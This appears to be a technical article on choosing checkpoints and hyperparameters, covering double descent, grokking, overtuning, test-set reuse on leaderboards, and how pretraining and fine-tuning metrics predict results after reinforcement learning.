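An example with two directions can reproduce the pattern. Let ηh be 0.1 for the steep direction and 0.001 for the shallow one. Before training, the steep direction contributes 1 to the test error and the shallow one contributes 0.5. Label noise eventually makes the steep direction overshoot its correct value by a fraction e, so its contribution after learning a fraction f is (f(1 + e) − 1)². The shallow direction has no noise and contributes 0.5(1 − f)², with its own value of f.

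| Steps | Test error, e = 0.1 | Test error, e = 0.5 | Test error, e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.64 |

With little noise, the error falls throughout. With moderate noise, it reaches its first minimum near step 10 and doesn't drop below that value until about step 370, so early stopping with a patience of 100 steps would miss the better model. With heavy noise, the error falls a second time but never gets back down to its first minimum, so stopping early is right.

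Stephenson and Lee found the same three outcomes in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. At the standard network size, test error showed no double descent when fewer than 2.5% of labels were wrong. Between 2.5% and 5%, the lowest test error came at the end of training, while at 10% it came at the first minimum. Nakkiran and colleagues, using a different optimiser, had found a benefit from longer training at 10%, so the range of label noise in which patience-based stopping misses the best checkpoint depends on the training setup.

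Nakkiran and colleagues proposed that test error peaks when the number of examples a training procedure can fit is close to the size of the training set. Stephenson and Lee consider their own results a counterexample. When they replaced the last layer's weights at each stage with an estimate of their values after unlimited training, the peak disappeared, and test error was no higher than with standard training. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* also attributes the pattern to parts of a network learning at different speeds, and reduces it by adjusting those parts' step sizes.

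*Forget Me Not* (2025) reports that late in training on noisy data, most of the examples the network newly memorised had correct labels, which would explain why test accuracy recovered.

A second fall in test loss doesn't always last. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026), the test loss of larger image-generating models reached a minimum after about 10,000 updates, rose and then fell again. But with still more training, every sufficiently flexible model returns to memorising its training images. Developers of such models who wait for the second fall still need to stop training at some point.

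### Grokking

Grokking is a more extreme delay, in which a model fits its training data almost perfectly long before it does well on held-out data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of the equations in a table of division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but validation accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to become almost perfect.

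Validation loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 and then began to fall again. A patience rule based on that loss would have had to allow roughly 100,000 steps without improvement to reach the eventual solution, which was almost perfect. The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. In another task, with 25% to 30% of the equations in the training set, removing a further 1% raised the median time to generalisation by 40% to 50%. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, more than halved the amount of data needed compared with most other changes to training.

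In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) attribute grokking to a mismatch in how training and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. Training loss can be low over a wide range of sizes, but test loss is low only within a narrower range. A network that starts with very large weights can therefore fit its training data quickly but generalise only after its weights have shrunk. The team used this idea to produce grokking on images, text and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic tasks.

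### How often patience stops too soon

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that double descent and grokking rarely matter in real applications. Suitable regularisation tends to remove double descent, and studies of how language models' performance changes with size generally don't find it. They describe grokking as largely limited to small, artificial datasets, and say that examples on other data require unusually large initial weights. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) produced similar delays in generalisation in image and language models, and shortened them with a training method that favours flat regions of the loss. However, it recreated setups that earlier researchers had designed to cause the delay, so it provides little evidence about ordinary training.

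Language models are harder to assess because pretraining usually passes through most of the text only once. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) examined 10 checkpoints of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters. It found that loss on groups of training texts levelled off well before accuracy rose on related test questions, though there was no general delay across all the data. The delays were longer for texts that the model took longer to learn.

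The method may exaggerate these delays. Li and colleagues grouped the test questions by the checkpoint at which the model's answers became consistently correct, so each group's accuracy jumps by construction. They also count a text as memorised if the model's loss on it is low and stable, which can be true before the model has trained on that text.

*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar lag in models with 35 to 130 million parameters. It used the content of the models' training text to divide grammar questions into two groups, one standing in for training examples and the other for validation examples. Accuracy consistently became high on the training group first. Neither kind of lag makes patience fail unless the validation criterion also goes without improvement for longer than the patience allows.

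## Hyperparameter search and overfitting the validation set

Developers choose among the checkpoints of one run and among runs with different hyperparameters, such as the learning rate or network size. A configuration is one value for each hyperparameter. The validation score usually has no slope that gradient descent could follow to a better configuration, so developers search by trial. They propose a configuration, train a model with it, score the model on the validation set and keep the best configuration so far. A long search can overfit the validation set, much as gradient descent can overfit the training set.

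### Search methods

Grid search tries every combination of a few chosen values for each hyperparameter. With five values each, two hyperparameters need 25 runs and six need 15,625. Random search draws each configuration at random. In 25 runs with two hyperparameters, it tries 25 different values of each, while the grid tries only five. This helps if only one of the two matters much. Sixty random configurations have a 95% chance of including at least one from the best 5% of the search space, however many hyperparameters there are.

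Bayesian optimisation uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next hyperparameter configuration. It fits a statistical model to those results to predict the validation scores of untried configurations and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. It then proposes a configuration with a high predicted score, a very uncertain prediction, or a balance of the two. It often needs fewer runs than random search to find a good configuration.

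Successive halving saves computation by ending poor runs early. Suppose developers train 64 configurations for one epoch, keep the best 32 and train those to two epochs, then keep 16 and train them to four, until one configuration reaches 64 epochs. The search takes 256 epochs of training, whereas training every configuration to the end would take 4,096. But it relies on early scores, which are another proxy. A configuration with a low learning rate, for example, may start slowly and finish best. *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports results from training 63 small models. The rank correlation between loss and final task score was −0.93 for the loss at the end of training, but only −0.42 for the loss a quarter of the way through.

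### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80%. On 1,000 validation cases, its measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.0126, or about 1.3 points. Suppose also that 100 configurations all produce models with this true accuracy, and that their measurement errors are independent. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring model will score about 83.2%, which is 3.2 points above its true accuracy purely by chance.

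| Configurations tried | Average inflation, 1,000 cases | Average inflation, 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 100 | 3.2 points | 1.0 point |
| 1,000 | 4.1 points | 1.3 points |

Real searches usually inflate the score less than this, because all the models are scored on the same validation cases and tend to fail on the same hard ones. Luck that the models share moves all their scores together, so it doesn't affect which one wins. For 100 configurations and 1,000 cases, the inflation falls from 3.2 points to 1.6 if, in every pair of models, exactly one is right on 8% of the cases.

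*GeNeX* (2026) points out that each validation check within a run is another chance to pick a lucky score. Searching over 100 runs with 50 checkpoints each means choosing among 5,000 scores, but neighbouring checkpoints are so similar that this inflates the best score much less than choosing among 5,000 unrelated models would.

A configuration can be a good choice even if its validation score is inflated. In this example all 100 configurations are equally good, so picking the luckiest loses no accuracy, and a fresh test set will correct the estimate. The choice suffers only when chance makes a worse configuration score higher than a better one. If one configuration has a true accuracy of 81% and the other 99 have 80%, the better one scores highest only about one time in 20, again with independent errors and 1,000 cases. The rest of the time the developers lose one percentage point of accuracy,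 which is much less than they overestimate their model by. With 10,000 cases, the better configuration scores highest about half the time.

### Overtuning

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, gave the harm a precise definition. A search is overtuned if it ends on a configuration with a higher true error than one that led the search earlier. Here is a short invented search, in which the test error stands for the true error:

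| Order tried | Validation error | Test error | Leads on validation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.27 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.25 | No |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.29 | Yes |

The search ends on configuration 4. Its overtuning is 0.29 − 0.27 = 0.02, because stopping after configuration 2 would have given a better model. Configuration 3 is better still, but it never had the lowest validation error, so it doesn't enter the calculation. Schneider and colleagues call the difference in test error between configuration 4 and the best configuration tried, here 0.04, the test regret. They call the gap between configuration 4's validation and test errors, here 0.05, meta-overfitting.

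To compare searches on different tasks, they divide overtuning by the largest improvement that any leading configuration achieved over the first one tried. In the example this is 0.02 / (0.32 − 0.27) = 0.4, so the search lost 40% of its largest improvement. They call overtuning severe when this ratio is above 1, because the final configuration is then worse than the first.

A reanalysis covered seven public collections of search results, spanning many datasets and types of model. In about 38.5% of the searches, no leading configuration improved the test score by more than 0.001. The reanalysis excluded these because dividing by a gain close to zero gives meaningless ratios. Of the remaining searches, about 60% had no overtuning and 70% had a ratio below 0.1, while 10% had severe overtuning. One collection had almost no overtuning, while two had some in over half of their searches and severe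 overtuning in more than 15%.

One collection allowed a closer look at the causes. It contained 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each, on datasets of 500 to 5,000 examples with two classes. Schneider and colleagues fitted statistical models to estimate the effect of each choice with the others held fixed. Converting their coefficients to multipliers gives:

| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Size of the ratio when there is some |
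|---|---|---|
| 5-fold cross-validation instead of a single split | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
| 5-fold cross-validation repeated five times instead of a single split | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| Cross-entropy instead of accuracy as the criterion | × 1.25 | × 0.46 |
| AUC instead of accuracy as the criterion | × 2.06 | × 0.80 |
| CatBoost (tree-based) instead of Elastic Net (linear) | × 5.0 | × 14.8 |

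More data and repeated cross-validation help reduce overtuning by making the validation score less noisy, but repeating 5-fold cross-validation five times means training 25 models for every configuration. Flexible models such as CatBoost were much more prone to overtuning than the linear model. Longer searches also made overtuning more likely, though the effect levelled off after several hundred configurations.

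Bayesian optimisation was slightly more likely than random search to cause any overtuning, but it reduced the size of the overtuning by about a quarter. One of the two Bayesian methods also had lower test regret. A rule for stopping the search early helped only a little, but it was tested only with 5-fold cross-validation, where overtuning was already mild.

Another remedy is to reshuffle the data, so that each configuration gets a new random split into training and validation cases. A configuration that suits one split then has no lasting advantage. Over all the random searches, reshuffling made overtuning slightly worse. When the searches used a single split and AUC, however, it cut both the odds and the size of overtuning by almost a quarter and lowered the test regret. It also widened the gap between the winner's validation and test scores by about 0.055 in those searches. This fits the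 arithmetic above, because models scored on separate splits no longer share the same chance errors, so the top score is more inflated even though the choice is better.

An overtuned search can still find a better model than one that isn't overtuned. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a search that tries one configuration, with a test error of 0.35, and another that tries ten and ends at 0.22 after passing through 0.20. Only the second search is overtuned. A more recent paper, *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), found little sign of overtuning. Validation and test results improved together over 200 trials for every search method compared, and none of the searches would have needed to stop early.

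### Choosing configurations by their loss

Cross-entropy is less noisy than accuracy and takes no extra computation to record, so developers often use it to compare configurations. Whether this works depends on what the search varies.

Jiang and colleagues' experiment is a favourable case. Their models learned to draw a small coloured grid from a description and to answer questions about such grids. The 63 configurations combined seven ways of merging the gradients from the two tasks, three mixtures of training data and three random seeds. The team measured every model's loss on the same batch of examples and used the average accuracy on the two tasks as the task score. Some configurations failed completely at drawing, which could have produced a strong correlation between loss and task score by itself, but among the 47 that mastered drawing the correlation was still −0.92. In about 5% of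 all pairs of configurations, the one with the lower loss was no better on either task and worse on at least one.

The models had only a few million parameters and trained for 900 steps on computer-generated data, so they probably had little chance to memorise examples. When models can memorise, developers need a held-out loss, because training loss is usually lowest without regularisation.

*Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (Brüel Gabrielsson, 2026) reports a case in which choosing by loss fails. The models predict a shopper's next action from a catalogue of roughly 100 million items. Scoring the whole catalogue at every step would be too slow, so training compares the true next item with a sample of wrong items, called negatives. About 16,000 negatives come from other positions in the same batch, and developers can add more at random from the catalogue.

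Brüel Gabrielsson found that, at the two largest computing budgets, the cross-entropy over the batch candidates was lowest with no extra negatives. But the ranking metrics over the catalogue, which measure what shoppers would see, kept improving up to 2.1 million extra negatives, the most tested. Choosing the number of extra negatives by the batch loss would therefore have given the worst ranking metrics. At smaller budgets, that number barely affected the ranking metrics.

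The batch candidates mislead because popular items turn up among them so often. Let p be the probability that an item comes next for this shopper and q its share of all events. A model trained only against batch candidates learns to score items in proportion to p/q:

| | p | q | p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Item B | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10 |

The model ranks B above A, although A is 20 times as likely to come next. Adding negatives sampled uniformly from the catalogue reduces this distortion. These negatives also take up part of the training signal, so the batch loss gets worse even though the catalogue ranking improves.

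Switching to the full training loss would not solve the problem, because the number of candidates changes with the setting. Random guessing has a cross-entropy of 9.7 with 16,384 candidates and 14.6 with 2.1 million. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem because none of their configurations changed what the loss measured. When a hyperparameter changes the loss, developers need a common measure to compare configurations fairly, preferably one computed under the conditions of use.

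Choosing a model by one metric can mislead, because a change that improves that metric can worsen another. *From Gradient-Boosted Trees to Deep Recommenders* (2026) describes a system that recommends products in customer support. A different rule for sampling negatives raised the system's PR-AUC, which measures how well the scores separate right products from wrong ones, from 0.524 to 0.629. But a metric that measures whether the right product ranked first for each customer contact fell from 0.486 to 0.450.

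### Reusing a test set

A test set becomes a shared validation set when researchers keep using its scores to decide what to try next. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, guards against this by splitting the test data into public and private parts. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, but Kaggle bases the final ranking on their scores on the private part.

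*The Ladder* (2015), by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, explains why repeated submissions can inflate public scores. If the public score is based on 1,000 yes-or-no cases, a contestant can raise it without any model. The contestant submits about 100 sets of random answers, reverses any set that scores below 50%, and takes a majority vote. The vote will get about 60% on the public cases and 50% on new ones. Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard that releases a new score only when it clearly beats the record, so the contestant would learn nothing from most random submissions.

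Two studies from 2019 found much less overfitting than this theory had led people to fear. One tested ImageNet models on newly collected photographs. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) recounts that the models' new ranking closely matched the old one, despite years of reuse of the old test images. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, but mostly because the new photographs differed somewhat from the old. In the other study, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows competitions with large gaps between public and private scores, but they were chosen for the size of the gap, so they don't indicate how common such gaps are.

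Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of breaking the rule deliberately. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, with eight types of model on each. In every search they tried 30 random configurations, then picked one by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, and compared the two on the test set:

| Benchmark | Gain from choosing on the test set | Change in ranking if everyone does it |
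|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.08 to 0.18 points | None |
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 0.72 to 1.56 points | None |
| CoLA (grammar) | 0.20 to 0.85 points | One neighbouring pair swaps |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 0.99 to 1.58 points | One neighbouring pair swaps |
| RTE (logical inference) | 1.26 to 2.81 points | None |

The top model never changed, and in 35 of the 40 cases the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. But when one model at a time had this advantage, 18 of the 40 overtook a model that had ranked above them. Published comparisons may well be uneven in the same way. Fregonara and colleagues list widely used code, including PyTorch's official ImageNet example, that picks the best checkpoint on the same data used to report the result. Their searches were random, and they acknowledge that a search method that learns from earlier test scores could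 overfit more.

Repeatedly using a test set to make choices is riskier when the set is small. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) examines one contest entry whose developers made choices using a public set of 103 images. Changes that moved the public score by more than about 0.01 tended to carry over to the private set, but smaller ones did not. With a standard error of 0.005 to 0.008, a public gain of 0.003 had only a 60% to 70% chance of being a real improvement. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), ARC Prize, which runs a contest of reasoning puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. The organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

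One explanation for the reassuring 2019 results is that researchers mostly respond to clear new records, which has much the same effect as Blum and Hardt's leaderboard. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved that this protection weakens when a benchmark reports many scores. With one overall score, the test set has to grow only with log k to stay reliable over k submissions. If users can weight many criteria as they like, it may have to grow with √k, because many more submissions can be the best under some weighting and each new record reveals something about the test data. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten.

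They tested this on stored results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. Their attack submitted thousands of random rules for sending each prompt to one of two models, then combined the rules by majority vote. It saw scores only for submissions that set a record, either on the overall average or on some trade-off between tasks:

| Benchmark | Score gap: overall records | Score gap: trade-off records | False winner: overall records | False winner: trade-off records |
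|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 3.9 points | 6.4 points | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 7.2 points | 10.5 points | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 2.0 points | 4.6 points | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM | 3.5 points | 11.9 points | 61% | 100% |

The score gap is the 90th percentile of the difference between scores on the reused test cases and scores on held-out ones. A false winner ranks first on the reused cases but not on the held-out ones. These results come from a deliberate attack, and Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development has similar effects.

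Hiding the test set does prevent a cruder problem, training on the answers. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), a small model trained on public test questions scored 92.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 80.9% for the best model on the official leaderboard.

Companies on commercial leaderboards have an added motive to pick their luckiest score. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking people to vote between two anonymous responses. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. They identified 27 private versions from Meta in the period before the release of Llama 4. In their simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Some of that gain may come from real differences in quality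 between versions, but luck also contributes to the published rating, and a company that submits one version doesn't get this advantage. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They recommended that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and limit the number of versions each company can test.

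## Language models: scores that mislead about the next training stage

Developers usually tune each stage of a language model's training on that stage's own score, such as cross-entropy for pretraining and benchmark accuracy for supervised fine-tuning. Separate teams often run fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But people use only the model from the last stage, and the checkpoint with the best score at one stage can be a poor starting point for the next.

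### Pretraining loss and coverage

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces it, so a pretrained model must assign at least a modest probability to good responses. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this property coverage and examine how well cross-entropy reflects it.

Let q(y|x) be the probability of response y to prompt x in the data, and p(y|x) the probability the model gives it. For a response drawn from the data, the coverage profile is

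Cov_N = P[ q(y|x) / p(y|x) ≥ N ].

This is the share of responses that are at least N times as likely in the data as in the model. Despite the name, a lower value is better.

KL divergence, the part of cross-entropy that training can reduce, is the mean of ln(q/p) over the same responses. Coverage is the share of these responses for which ln(q/p) is at least ln N, so it measures the upper tail of the log ratio.

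Suppose the data pairs each prompt with its only correct response. Model A gives that response a probability of 0.1 on every prompt. Model B gives it 0.99 on 90% of prompts and one in a million on the rest.

| | Cross-entropy | Cov_N at N = 20 | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.30 | 0 | 10.0% | 99.997% |
| Model B | 1.39 | 0.10 | 89.1% | 90.0% |

Model B has the lower loss and does much better when it answers only once. But if a program can check answers reliably, model A does better at best-of-100, which succeeds whenever at least one of the 100 samples is right. If model B's probability of giving the right answer on the hard prompts had risen from one in a billion to one in a million, its cross-entropy would have fallen by 0.69, but 100 samples would still almost never include the right answer.

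Chen and colleagues proved that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work well, provided that successful responses are common enough in the data. They say the minimum conditions for reinforcement learning are still unclear.

A low KL divergence guarantees some coverage, because Cov_N is at most KL / (ln N − 1) for N above e. But KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a response. If it averages 0.01 per token, a 1,000-token response has a KL divergence of 10, and the bound limits Cov_N to 10% only when N reaches about e¹⁰¹. Actual coverage can be far better than the bound guarantees. When Chen and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs, the final KL divergence grew in proportion to path length, while coverage stayed about the same.

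KL divergence and Cov_N can differ greatly even when there are only two possible responses, 0 and 1. Suppose response 1 has a probability of 0.005 and a model learns the frequencies from 100 examples. There is a 61% chance that none of the examples is a 1. In that case, the best-fitting model gives response 1 a probability of zero, and the KL divergence is infinite because it includes the term 0.005 × ln(0.005 / 0). But Cov_N is only 0.005 for any N of 2 or more, because the model covers response 0, which occurs the other 99.5% of the time. With 5,000 examples, the learned frequency of response 1 will almost certainly be more than half the true one, which makes Cov_N zero at N = 2.

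The paper's main theorem supports using cross-entropy as a training loss. Any response with a ratio of at least N adds at least ln N to the model's loss, compared with a model that matches the data, so with enough data, a model that leaves many responses uncovered cannot have the lowest training loss. But Chen and colleagues also proved that coverage on new data can improve faster than cross-entropy does, and without the same dependence on length. Cross-entropy can therefore rank checkpoints badly even when it is a good training loss.

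### Choosing a checkpoint for coverage

Another graph experiment produced the same kind of bad ranking. In 90% of the fine-tuning examples, the correct path followed one rule, and in the other 10% it followed the opposite rule. Although the graph contained enough information to tell which rule applied, this was too hard for the model to work out. KL divergence fell throughout training, but coverage was best partway through, when the model handled both kinds of graph about equally well. Coverage then got worse as the model came to favour the common rule.

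The same reversal appears in a simplified calculation, where the model with the lower loss does better on single tries but worse over ten. A model that follows each rule half the time has a cross-entropy of 0.69. It finds the right path on 50% of single tries and within ten tries on 99.9% of graphs. A model that follows the common rule 90% of the time has a cross-entropy of 0.33. It succeeds on 82% of single tries and within ten tries on 96.5% of graphs. Similarly, in the experiment, KL divergence predicted pass@N about as well as coverage did for small N, but less well for large N.

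Developers usually cannot compute coverage directly, because they do not know the true probabilities in the data. Chen and colleagues propose a tournament in which the candidate checkpoints stand in for the data distribution:

1. Compute the probability that each checkpoint gives to each response in a held-out set.
2. For every pair of checkpoints, find the share of responses to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability.
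3. Record each checkpoint's largest share against any rival.
4. Keep the checkpoint for which this number is smallest.

With models A and B and N = 20, model B never gives a response more than 9.9 times the probability that model A gives it, so model A's number is 0. On a tenth of the prompts, model A gives a response 100,000 times the probability that model B gives it, so model B's number is 0.10. The tournament therefore keeps model A, although model B has the lower loss. In the graph experiment, the tournament also picked checkpoints with a better pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence.

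The experiment used small models and was designed to produce this conflict, so it does not show how often the conflict occurs in ordinary pretraining. The coverage profile is also strict because it depends on the probability of a whole response, so a model that reaches the right answer by different reasoning can succeed despite poor coverage.

Research on larger models is mixed. Chen and colleagues cite work that uses pretraining loss to forecast benchmark results as models grow, but they also cite four studies in which loss was not a sufficient guide and a lower loss sometimes went with worse results. Loss is probably more reliable for comparing models that differ greatly in size or training length, where most abilities improve together, than for choosing between checkpoints with nearly equal losses. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes another 2026 study, which applied reinforcement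 learning to checkpoints from the middle of pretraining. Reasoning improved substantially even from fairly early checkpoints, so reinforcement learning can help before a model reaches its lowest pretraining loss.

### Fine-tuning past the lowest validation loss

In supervised fine-tuning, a language model's responses can keep improving after its validation loss has reached its lowest point. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reported that its fine-tuned models were overfitting by validation loss after one epoch, but that more epochs improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings of the responses. The team therefore chose its final fine-tuned model by reward-model score. As in classification, overconfidence can raise the validation loss even while the responses are improving.

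*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports a similar pattern for models that write long reasoning chains. Accuracy on competition mathematics and programming rose until about the fifth epoch and then levelled off. The paper suggests that some overfitting may help because a model in use has to continue from its own words (exposure bias). A model that fits the training examples more closely may make fewer early mistakes that throw off the rest of its answer.

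### High scores before reinforcement learning, lower scores after

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found the opposite problem. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, first by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions to mathematics problems and then by reinforcement learning (RL) with automatically checked answers. They tested the models on seven mathematics benchmarks after each stage.

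Repeating examples for more epochs usually raised the score after fine-tuning, but it could leave the model worse after reinforcement learning. Mistral-NeMo-12B improved for up to four epochs of fine-tuning, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped rising after two. Compared with two epochs, eight produced a better model after fine-tuning but a visibly worse one after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning also greatly improved Qwen3-4B's immediate score, but its score after reinforcement learning was lower than with no fine-tuning.

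Training on the shortest solutions also raised scores quickly, probably because they resembled what the model already wrote, but it led to lower scores after reinforcement learning than training on a random selection. Some repetition did help, however. In most experiments, two epochs on half the examples gave higher scores than one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

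For Llama 3 8B, pass@1 after fine-tuning explained 43% of the variation in the final score. Kang and colleagues tested two other predictors: loss on held-out worked solutions, and pass@64. These are the rank correlations between predicted and actual final scores:

| What varied | Model | Pass@1 | Validation loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs and number of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
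| Epochs and number of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | Not used | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | Not used | 0.98 |

They did not use validation loss to compare selections of examples, because each selection had its own kind of solution and there was no common validation set.

Each row of the table covers only 10 to 17 fine-tuned models. The predictions of exact scores were also less certain than those of rankings. For Mistral models trained for different numbers of epochs, validation loss explained 79% of the variation in final scores (standard error 26 percentage points) and pass@1 explained 29% (standard error 38 percentage points). All the results concern mathematics and one reinforcement learning method, GRPO.

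### Why pass@k and validation loss can predict the outcome

GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and uses their average reward as the baseline, so a group that is all wrong or all right provides no training signal.

Suppose model C always solves half the problems and never solves the others, while model D has a 30% chance of solving any problem on each try. Model C has the higher pass@1, 0.50 against 0.30, but its pass@64 is still 0.50, while model D's is almost 1. With 16 answers per problem, as in Kang and colleagues' runs, each of model C's groups is entirely right or entirely wrong, so it cannot improve. More than 99% of model D's groups contain both right and wrong answers.

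Developers can estimate pass@k without drawing many separate sets of k answers. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Kang and colleagues used 256 samples per problem. With four correct answers among the 256, pass@1 is 0.016 but pass@64 is 0.69.

Validation loss is a less direct signal. When it rises over repeated epochs, the model is often putting more probability on the wording and methods it has memorised. Its samples then vary less, so they are less likely to include a right answer to a problem it usually gets wrong.

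The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss sometimes also has the best pass@k. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on programming tasks, the epoch with the lowest validation loss was among those with the best pass@100. On one benchmark the loss was 0.409, 0.389 and 0.444 after the first, second and third epochs, so training for a fixed three epochs was too long.

A rise in validation loss can therefore be harmless if people will use the fine-tuned model as it is, but a warning sign if the model will next be trained with reinforcement learning. The InstructGPT ratings measured the quality of the fine-tuned model's own responses, which is the right measure for the first purpose. Before reinforcement learning, developers also need to know how much the model can still improve, which pass@1 and ratings of single responses do not measure.

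### Replications and counter-evidence

Other researchers have found the same effect of long fine-tuning. *EvoLM* (2025), which varied fine-tuning from 1 to 32 epochs, found that scores on familiar kinds of problem levelled off at about eight epochs and that too many epochs limited the later gains from reinforcement learning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, used a model with 4 billion parameters from the same project and compared 2 epochs with 32. They also tried to repair the overtrained model before reinforcement learning by averaging its parameters with those of the original model and resetting the neurons most responsible for its overconfidence. These are average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

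| Fine-tuning | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 10.8 | 20.0 |
| 32 epochs | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| 32 epochs, then repair | 8.1 | 19.7 |

The repaired model had the lowest score before reinforcement learning but finished close to the best. The entropy of the model's next-token predictions, a measure of their variety, was 0.184 after 2 epochs and 0.024 after 32. On one benchmark, the gap between pass@k and pass@1 was 15.3 points after 2 epochs and 11.2 after 32.

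Thirty-two epochs is extreme repetition. The pattern was also less consistent on customer-service tasks that involve tool use. The overtrained model scored lower in the retail setting (70.3 against 78.3) but higher in the airline setting (19.9 against 16.1).

Stopping fine-tuning too early can also be harmful. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) started reinforcement learning from a 30-billion-parameter model after 1, 8 and 16 epochs of fine-tuning. Training eventually collapsed from the epoch-1 and epoch-16 checkpoints, although the epoch-16 checkpoint had a higher pass@1 than the epoch-8 one. The team had used pass@k and response length to decide when to stop fine-tuning.

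In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) recommend starting reinforcement learning once validation loss is within 2% of its minimum, and say that a rise of up to 10% above the minimum is sometimes acceptable. With 889,000 training examples, switching early gave an estimated ceiling of 80.7 points, compared with 84.0 for switching once the loss had plateaued. The ceilings are extrapolated to unlimited reinforcement learning, so they are less certain than measured scores.

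Ding and colleagues measured every model's loss on the same 199 held-out solutions, so they could also use validation loss to compare datasets, which Kang and colleagues had been unable to do. The lowest loss reached with each dataset had a correlation of −0.92 with the estimated ceiling. In a smaller test with Llama 3.2 3B, the correlation with the best score actually reached was −0.96, but the scores after fine-tuning also ranked the datasets correctly. Reinforcement learning added less than three points in that test, while the datasets differed by more than 40, so it was unlikely to change their order.

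The 10% allowance may be too generous for some models. In *SignalReasoner* (2026), which trained models on the mathematics of wireless signals, validation loss rose only 4%, from 0.684 to about 0.71. Starting reinforcement learning from the final checkpoint still gave noticeably worse accuracy than starting from an earlier one.

However, *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model until it had almost memorised its examples did no harm. The benefit of later reinforcement learning rose sharply once the fine-tuning loss fell to about 0.16, reached its maximum near 0.05 and did not decline when the loss fell further to 0.0004. The overtrained model in Liu and colleagues' study had a similarly low training loss, 0.002, so memorisation alone cannot explain why it did worse.

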